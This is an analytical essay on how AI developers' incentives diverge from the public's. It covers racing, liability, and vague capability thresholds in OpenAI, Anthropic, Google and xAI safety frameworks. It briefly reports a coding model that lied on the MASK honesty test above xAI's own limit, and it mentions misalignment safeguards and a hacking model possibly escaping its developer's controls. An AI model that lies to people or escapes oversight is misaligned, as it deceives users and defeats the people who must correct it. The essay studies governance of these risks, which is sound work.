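The developer's and the public's interests conflict only when the risk of catastrophe is between 2% and 5%. The developer bears a tenth of the possible loss, but it also gets only a quarter of the gain, so the highest risk it would accept is fairly close to the public's limit. If it could capture the whole $200 billion, it would accept a risk of up to 20%.

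Whether society should believe a developer's statement that a model is safe depends on how many models developers would release but society would stop. Suppose that of 100 models, 70 carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, 10 carry 4% and 20 carry 10%. The average risk is 2.75%, so society would stop them all if it knew nothing more. The developers of the 20 most dangerous models have no reason to hide the danger, because they don't want to release them either. Developers will call the other 80 safe. Those 80 carry an average risk of about 0.9%, so society should accept the reassurance, although it would stop the 10 models with a 4% risk if it could identify them. If instead 50 of those 80 carried a 4% risk and 30 carried 0.5%, their average risk would be about 2.7%, and society should ignore the reassurance.

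### Harm that other people bear

The developer's limit is higher than society's partly because $9 trillion of the possible loss falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how this affects how quickly an economy adopts a new technology. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. A disaster damages every sector using the new technology, with more damage the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors cannot then switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

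Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly, starting where a disaster would do the least harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of eventually happening and would cost a sector one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the eventual benefits.

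Private firms follow the same rule, except that each counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In one illustration, firms count only the square root of the true damage, so if a disaster in their sector would do damage equal to four times output, they act as if it would do damage equal to twice output. When it would be best for society if a quarter of sectors had adopted the technology, three-quarters will have done so. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

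These firms use the technology rather than develop it, and the number of years depends on assumed growth rates and damages. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same pace however widely firms use the technology. If people learned more from early use, some early adoption would be worth the risk. But firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage, which is also true of developers.

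Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers do too little safety research because they pay the cost up front and much of the benefit goes to rivals. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance, but the argument about research doesn't depend on insurance being the remedy.

### Losses capped by the company's worth

A court can order a company to pay $10 trillion, but nobody can collect more than the company has. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. This limit affects both whether a developer will risk a disaster and how much it will spend to make one less severe. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1%, and a safeguard would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. The safeguard would reduce society's expected harm by $80 billion, but it is worth nothing to a developer with $1 trillion, which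 would be bankrupt either way. The prospect of a government rescue makes the problem worse. As Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, governments cannot credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry.

Insurers can normally help because they can pay more than the company could and can charge more for riskier conduct. But Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

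Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would have courts award extra damages in smaller cases that point to the same danger. Suppose a type of failure carries $1 billion of expected harm that victims could not recover in court, and is likely to cause ten smaller accidents that do reach court. Adding $100 million to the damages in each of those cases would make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk in advance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also make developers liable without proof of negligence and require more insurance as models gain dangerous capabilities.

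Trout (2024) objects that such damages might be unconstitutional, that accidents correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would vary so much that developers might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that liability works poorly for uninsurable harm when smaller warning accidents are unlikely, and that it can't hold a developer responsible for making its rivals hurry.

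Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run, set according to the estimated risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying independent experts and the developers themselves, who know a lot about it. It would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy when most others are honest. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its own fee, so the government could exclude each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Because payments would depend on the answers, they would not be cheap talk. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

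### The gain from being first

Even developers that fear a disaster equally may cut corners to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

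In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. These balance when

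s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the formulas for this version and for two others give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Speed has no value to society in this model, so the public would want full safety, and so would the teams if they didn't mind who won. An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption for companies that could make good money in second place. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. An honest announcement about an AI system's abilities can therefore make a race more dangerous. With moderate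 enmity, though, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates developers' desire to win from their tendency to count only part of the danger they each create. Gan's example has three developers and takes its main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the final stretch to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developers could agree on the single pace that served them best as a group, that stretch would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

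A developer in the race accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083. If the developers acted together, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 is the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.005 comes from ignoring danger to rivals, and 0.075 comes from the hope of winning.

The large share for winning partly results from the method, because Gan assumes how fast developers race and then works out how much the prize must matter to explain that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing developer's threshold is about 7 times the group's rather than 33 times. If the chance is below about 12%, no prize would explain the assumed speed. These figures are therefore illustrative. The slower pace is the one that best serves the developers as a group, since the calculation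 leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Racing can therefore work against even the developers' shared interest.

### If a rival would go ahead anyway

So far, the release example has assumed that holding back removes all the risk. Suppose that a developer pausing alone removes only a quarter of it, because rivals carry on. The developer would still give up $50 billion but would avoid only a quarter of its expected loss, so its limit rises from 5% to 20%. Society's limit rises from 2% to 8% for a lone pause, but stays at 2% for a joint pause that removes all the risk.

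If the risk of catastrophe is 6%, neither the developer nor society would want the developer to pause alone, though society would want developers to pause together. So a developer that keeps building may still be sincere when it warns of the danger. If the risk is 10%, society would want the developer to stop even if it were the only one to do so, but the developer would continue.

The 8% limit assumes that a lone pause costs society the full $200 billion, but rivals that carried on would supply many of the same benefits. If they supplied three-quarters of them, the pause would cost society only $50 billion, and society's limit would fall back to 2%. The developer would recover none of its lost profit, which would go to those rivals, so the disputed range would run from 2% to 20%.

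Gan finds a figure close to a quarter. When one of the three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding everyone would achieve. Under other assumptions about the prize, rivals would respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

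The belief that rivals will go ahead anyway may also be mistaken or partly self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a developer that treats its rivals' speed as fixed overestimates what it gains by hurrying.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-seeking firms choose their speed while safety research advances steadily. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without a regulator. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping to that pace are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

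Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both keep pace with safety research. The firms are then better off both keeping pace than both racing if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above about 10% a year. In the model, the firms don't care about anyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that caring about them would make restraint easier.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that rivals' behaviour matters more than attitudes to risk. In the experiment, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their measured risk preferences did not explain their choices, and the planned comparison between risk levels found no supported effect. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's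 behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants had far less at stake than a company does, so the results are evidence about how people react to a race, not about how often developers take risks.

### Why optimists end up in charge

Even a company whose interests match the public's could take too much risk if its leaders underestimate the danger. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, along with the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay.

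Suppose the true risk of a project is 6%, and ten possible founders honestly estimate it at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%. Their average is right. But if each will go ahead only at 5% or less, the four who do will have an average estimate of 3.5%, and they will sincerely tell the public that the risk is much lower than it is. Raising the penalties for a disaster would lower that limit and reduce the number who go ahead, but those who remained would be even more optimistic. If the limit fell to 3%, only the founders with estimates of 2% and 3% would continue.

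Leaders who speak openly about catastrophic danger can still be optimistic about their own company. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, but that their own team will handle it better than anyone else's, has a strong reason to start a company. The public should therefore discount a developer's claims about its own safety more than its claims about the danger of AI in general.

### Do mission, governance and staff close the gap?

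Developers can reply that they differ from ordinary companies. Some have legal structures meant to protect a public mission, and many of their staff joined because they worry about AI's dangers.

In the release example, even a little concern for others makes a large difference. A developer that gives other people's gains and losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own counts a gain of $65 billion and a possible loss of $1.9 trillion. Its limit therefore falls from 5% to 3.4%, which closes just over half the gap with society's 2%. But if pausing alone removes only a quarter of the risk, the same developer would continue at a risk of up to about 14%. Even a developer that weighed everyone equally would continue at up to 8% if pausing meant losing the full $200 billion. A sense of mission may make a developer more determined to continue if it believes that a less careful company would take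 its place.

The best-known test of a governance structure came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within days he was back as chief executive. The episode shows that a board with formal control could not enforce a major decision against opposition from the company's staff and main investor, though it doesn't show whether the board's judgement was right. Safety-minded staff may still influence a developer's daily work, but most of the workforce sided with the chief executive in that dispute.

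Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public benefit, but this legal form doesn't specify how much weight the public gets. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the company's public benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results, and that the filing treats harms to other people mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from such documents how much profit the company would give up for safety.

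The calls to slow down in September 2026 are weak evidence of public spirit, because selfish developers could also support a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's model, developers that care only about their own profits would like everyone to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. Giving up revenue or a lead without any assurance that rivals would follow would be much stronger evidence of public spirit.

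### How far interests diverge in each domain

The gap between developers' interests and the public's varies widely across safety decisions. The gap sizes below are judgements based on the incentives described above.

| Decision | Divergence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of model weights | Small | The developer would lose its most valuable asset |
| Preventing misuse for weapons | Moderate | Most victims are outsiders, but dangerous users bring in little revenue |
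| Preventing loss of control | Moderate, but large in a close race | Everyone fears the worst outcome, but haste and optimism raise the risk developers accept |
| Reporting incidents | Large | The developer bears the embarrassment, while others get much of the benefit |
| Slowing the pace of development | Very large for a developer acting alone | It gives up its lead and removes only part of the risk |

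Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Security that keeps competitors from stealing the weights also protects the public. The developer's and the public's interests differ on how much to spend on stopping the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, because strict security slows the developer's research and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others.

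A developer gains almost nothing from a customer who wants to make a pathogen, so it has good reason to refuse the most obvious requests. Its interests conflict with the public's over filters that also turn away legitimate biologists and security researchers. The conflict is worse if investigators are unlikely to trace an attack to a particular model, since the developer would then escape even the part of the loss it could afford to pay.

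Ordinary commercial motives give developers some reason to prevent loss of control, because customers don't want an AI agent that ignores instructions. These motives do less to prevent a rare, severe failure inside the company before release, when months of extra checking could let a competitor take the lead. Developers' optimism also matters more for loss of control than for theft, since there have been no catastrophes to correct a mistaken estimate of the risk.

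Incident reports help rivals and regulators prevent the same mistake, but they bring the reporting company bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Developers acting together would not necessarily fix this. They might all gain from a slower race, but they might also all prefer to keep accidents that could lead to stricter regulation from the public. California's requirement to report critical incidents partly makes up for the missing incentive, but developers can still choose whether to disclose near misses that fall outside its definition.

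How far developers' and the public's interests diverge on pace depends heavily on what rivals do. In the invented example, if a joint pause removed all the risk, the two would disagree only at risks between 2% and 5%, whereas a developer acting alone would continue at risks up to 20%. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because firms that can hide new capabilities until release can each build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits of safety controls but sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race, though it could reduce risk if it leads developers to put more effort into safety.

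## Vague capability thresholds as coarse messages

A developer may learn a lot about a model's dangers in months of testing, but the public mostly hears whether the model has reached one of a few capability thresholds. Each reported level covers a wide range of danger, and outsiders often can't tell where the boundaries between levels are.

A message is coarse if it covers a wide range, and vague if the edges of that range are blurred. "The danger is above 0.5", on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, is coarse but not vague, because anyone who knew the exact danger could check whether it was true. If a message is vague, two honest people who both knew the exact danger might still disagree about whether it applied. The ranges that Crawford and Sobel derived from a speaker's bias are coarse but never vague, while most real thresholds are both.

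### What "reached" and "not reached" tell outsiders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

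High therefore covers everything from a model that has just begun to make hacking easier to one that falls barely short of Critical. Its lower edge is also uncertain. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Outsiders can't tell from the label whether OpenAI found the capability or only failed to rule it out. OpenAI had precise scores from one set of hacking exercises, 27% for a model tested in August 2025 and 76% for one tested in November, but its definition of High doesn't mention any score.

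Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's reports on individual models call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of only a few hundred. These details leave less room for disagreement about whether a model has reached a threshold, but some remains because nobody can test the model by having a team build the weapon.

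Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains the most numbers. Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A year at the threshold would then bring two years of progress, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, that year would multiply it by 81.

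In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, not on how much AI contributes to it. Suppose progress on some index would have slowed from 10 points a year to 4, but AI tools kept it at 10. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as without the tools, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace suggests a continuing trend rather than a runaway one. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

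Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the one for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Because this level is defined by consequences, an outsider who knew exactly which systems a model could break into would still need Google's forecast of what attackers would do with it to tell whether the model had reached it. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level, but may move them if it judges that the model is still far from that level.

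| Threshold | What "reached" tells an outsider | What "not reached" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | The model may make large-scale attacks much easier | Useful help for skilled attackers |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | The model may defeat strong defences largely on its own | Anything within High, including automated attacks on moderately protected companies |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model could help people with basic training make a known type of weapon | Substantial help for experts |
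| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model could stand in for a rare specialist | Speeding up a team that already has one |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace the research staff, or progress has doubled in speed | AI doing much of the research while the overall pace holds steady |
| Google, critical level (cyber) | Google expects severe added harm if it takes no precautions | Harm that Google judges less than severe |

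"Not reached" is the weaker message in every row, as the theory predicts for reassurance from a speaker who wants leniency. In April 2026 Google made one of its reassurances more precise by adding lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, including chemical and biological attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Saying that a model reaches neither level now places its capability in a narrower range than "not reached" did before.

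### Stein's Federal Reserve

Jeremy Stein's *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989) explains why an institution might announce a range when it has an exact figure in mind. In his model, the Federal Reserve has a private policy goal, and today's market prices depend partly on what traders expect it to do later. The Fed would gain by shifting those expectations, so traders can't take an exact announcement at face value, though they can believe a range.

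In a simplified version with invented numbers, the Fed wants the dollar's value to change by some amount between −10% and +10%. Traders know that it will push the dollar only 80% of the way, because pushing harder would interfere with its other aims, and they immediately move the price to where they expect it to end up. If the Fed wants a 5% rise and says so, it gets only 4%. Announcing 6.25% would get it exactly 5% if traders believed it. Traders know the Fed has this incentive to exaggerate, so exact figures lose their meaning, just as a developer's exact reports of danger did.

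Suppose the Fed can say only "up" or "down". Traders who hear "up" expect an average goal of 5%, so the dollar rises by 4%. That is too much for a Fed that wants a rise of only 1%, but saying "down" would make the dollar fall by 4%, which is worse, so it tells the truth. The Fed can also divide each direction in two, with "slightly up" covering goals below 3.3% and "strongly up" covering the rest. The range for larger goals is twice as wide because the Fed is more tempted to exaggerate when its goal is larger.

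Stein's model is closer to a developer's threshold for its own conduct than Crawford and Sobel's is, because Stein's Fed reports its own intentions rather than a fact about the world. Suppose only the developer knows how dangerous a model would have to be for the developer to withhold it. If regulators believed an exact figure and relaxed accordingly, the developer would name a stricter one than it meant to apply. With only two or three levels to choose from, it must either tell the truth or claim a policy much stricter than its own, which it might then face demands to follow.

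So a scale with two levels isn't in itself a sign of bad faith, and a developer that published ten levels might be less credible. Stein's model can explain why OpenAI has only High and Critical. But because the model's ranges have precise boundaries, it can't explain why people can disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened". Even an institution with reasons to be imprecise can sometimes commit to a number that outsiders can check, as the Fed did in 2012 when it adopted a public inflation target of 2%.

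### Blurred edges

Barton Lipman argued in *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009) that vagueness only does harm when speaker and listener want the same thing. Suppose a developer and a regulator with identical interests have two words, "low" and "high". If the developer says "high" whenever the danger is above 0.5, the regulator's average squared error is 0.021. If the developer instead chooses a word by coin toss whenever the danger is between 0.4 and 0.6, the error rises to 0.026, with no benefit to either. In each borderline case, one word serves the regulator at least as well as the other, so the developer might as well always use that one. Lipman therefore found it puzzling that every human language is full of vague words. He suspected that speakers have a vague view of the world to begin with, rather than a precise one that they then blur.

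Another possible explanation for vagueness is conflicting interests. In *Intentional Vagueness* (2014), Andreas Blume and Oliver Board studied a language in which listeners don't always understand the same message in the same way. They found that having to use such a language can leave people better off because it softens the conflict between them. They also found that speakers often choose to be less precise than they could be and that, in the equilibria Blume and Board consider stable, speakers become less precise as interests diverge.

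The earlier regulator example shows how an unreliable message can help. With a bias of 0.25, no message could convey anything if it always arrived as sent. Suppose one reassurance in ten reaches the regulator as a warning, perhaps because an outside test gives false alarms. In one equilibrium, developers then reassure when the danger is below 0.83 and warn when it is above. Some warnings now come from models below 0.83, so the regulator responds to a warning with a restriction of 0.75 instead of 0.92. A developer with a danger of 0.90 wants a restriction of 0.65. It would reassure and get 0.42 if a warning led to 0.92, but it prefers to warn when a warning leads to 0.75. The false alarms therefore make developers of dangerous models willing to warn, and the regulator's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063.

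Precautionary labelling may have a similar effect. If OpenAI calls a model High whenever it can't rule the capability out, the label is less damning, and the company may find it easier to use when the danger is real. But the example works because the developer can't choose which reassurances turn into warnings. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends how to handle a model and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A developer that judges its own borderline cases can settle each one in its own favour, which leaves outsiders with a less precise label and no better warning of real danger.

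### Ignorance, learning and the law

Developers have innocent reasons for vagueness too. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This is an example of what Lipman calls a vague view of the world. The admission weakens Anthropic's assurances, which is a reason to believe it. But Anthropic made it while announcing a policy that dropped its pledge to pause, so it could also use the admission to justify that change.

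Developers may also prefer vague thresholds because they are still learning how to measure capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In its review a year later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests hadn't been designed to establish that margin and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It replaced several specific requirements like this one with more general ones.

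Legal caution is a third possibility, since California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with SB 53 just before it took effect. The compliance document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. OpenAI also wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for European rules, and it continues to use its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. But SB 53 can't have caused the original vagueness, because OpenAI wrote the current wording of High and Critical in April 2025, before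 California passed the act.

The strategic explanation is that a vague threshold lets a developer avoid the consequences of crossing it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But when a result is ambiguous, an honest employee may well find one reading less convincing if they know it would delay a product by months.

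### How Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks

The most detailed evidence on how vague the frameworks are comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

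| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
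| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could make up much of its shortfall by adopting practices that other companies already use.

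These scores rate documents, not conduct. A company with good private practices would score badly if its document was thin, and another could score well by setting a clear threshold that was far too high. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious for a young industry, scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the rewritten one. Even so, the low scores for analysing risks support the complaint about vague thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable definition.

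### Telling the explanations apart

Immature measurement can explain much of the vagueness about thresholds, but the table suggests that it doesn't explain why developers don't say who makes decisions. The gap between the median and the best scores is smallest for analysing risks, where the science is weakest and even the best practices reach only 39%. It is widest for governance, where a company needs no new science to state who can veto a release or whether it has a chief risk officer.

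If developers are vague for strategic reasons, their thresholds should be vaguest where their interests differ most from the public's. In the earlier comparison, those interests differed most over the pace of development, yet the thresholds for AI research are among the most numerical. For instance, OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. This is evidence against the strategic explanation, at least for the wording of the thresholds.

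Developers' promises about what they will do once a model crosses a threshold follow a different pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for costly steps like pausing. Uncertainty about the best response could explain some of this vagueness, but a developer that wanted credit for a pledge without having to carry it out would also write this way.

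Timing is a better way to tell why thresholds are vague. If the cause is poor tests, wording should sharpen as tests improve. Google DeepMind (2025) said in September 2025 that it had sharpened its critical levels, and Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could mean two things. If the vagueness is strategic, it should increase as models approach a threshold. This seems to have happened at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left them out.

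The same framework also shows why a developer might regret being precise. According to Gallagher, it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. The precise limit didn't stop the first release, but unlike a vague one, it let outsiders see the conflict at once and gave them reason to wonder about the later score just under it.

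Researchers could get stronger evidence by recording every change to a threshold along with the developer's latest test results at the time. If developers loosen wording mainly when a model is about to cross a threshold, the strategic explanation gains support. If they revise thresholds that models are far from crossing just as often, and in both directions, learning is more likely. If only the documents with legal force become vaguer, legal caution is probably the reason. xAI's case is one observation, and Anthropic's revisions are hard to classify because clarifying that a steady pace of progress doesn't count made the threshold both clearer and harder to reach.

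### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not applying the safeguards its framework required for such a model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

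The disputed safeguards were against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also carry out long tasks without human direction. It said it had no robust way to measure this ability, which it calls long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

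The critics have the better reading. OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and attaches no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's account of what it meant is not absurd, because the neighbouring column mentions long-range autonomy when it describes how a skilled hacking model might escape OpenAI's controls. But a reader would have to take that condition from the description of the risk and apply it to the list of requirements.

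OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on autonomy, which the company can't measure. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained the High classification as a precaution. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way, it would have assumed that the model might have it and applied the safeguards. Instead, it treated uncertainty as a reason to apply the label but as a reason not to apply the safeguards, which are more demanding. The strategic explanation predicts that a developer would use its discretion to avoid the more demanding step.

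Outsiders could therefore still infer from the word High that OpenAI believed the model might be good at hacking, but they could no longer infer which protections OpenAI would apply. No independent body existed to settle the matter before the release, and a state that wanted to enforce such a clause would first have to persuade a court of what it meant.

### Was calling Astra "Critical" informative?

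On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated its framework's definition of Critical and described stricter security, monitoring of the model's actions, and a pause on internal work that didn't yet meet the new controls. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra and reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

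The theory gives a reason to believe this kind of statement, because a developer that wants leniency doesn't want its model to seem more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's own framework also attached heavy consequences to the word "Critical". Suppose an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that Astra had reached Critical, and that OpenAI would announce this for 80% of models that had and 10% of models that hadn't. The announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%.

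The 10% may be too low, because the label was also an advertisement to customers, investors and governments that OpenAI had built an exceptionally capable system, just when the company was about to sell it. If the label's value as advertising led OpenAI to use it for 40% of models that fell short, the estimate would rise only to 46%. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier had also made it riskier to withhold the label. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack, but it would have found it very hard to explain a second incident involving a model it had described as merely High.

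The restrictions make the advertising explanation less convincing. Reserving the strongest abilities for a few testers gives up sales, and OpenAI also promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model, who could have discovered an empty boast. An estimate nearer 77% than 46% seems reasonable, though both depend on invented rates.

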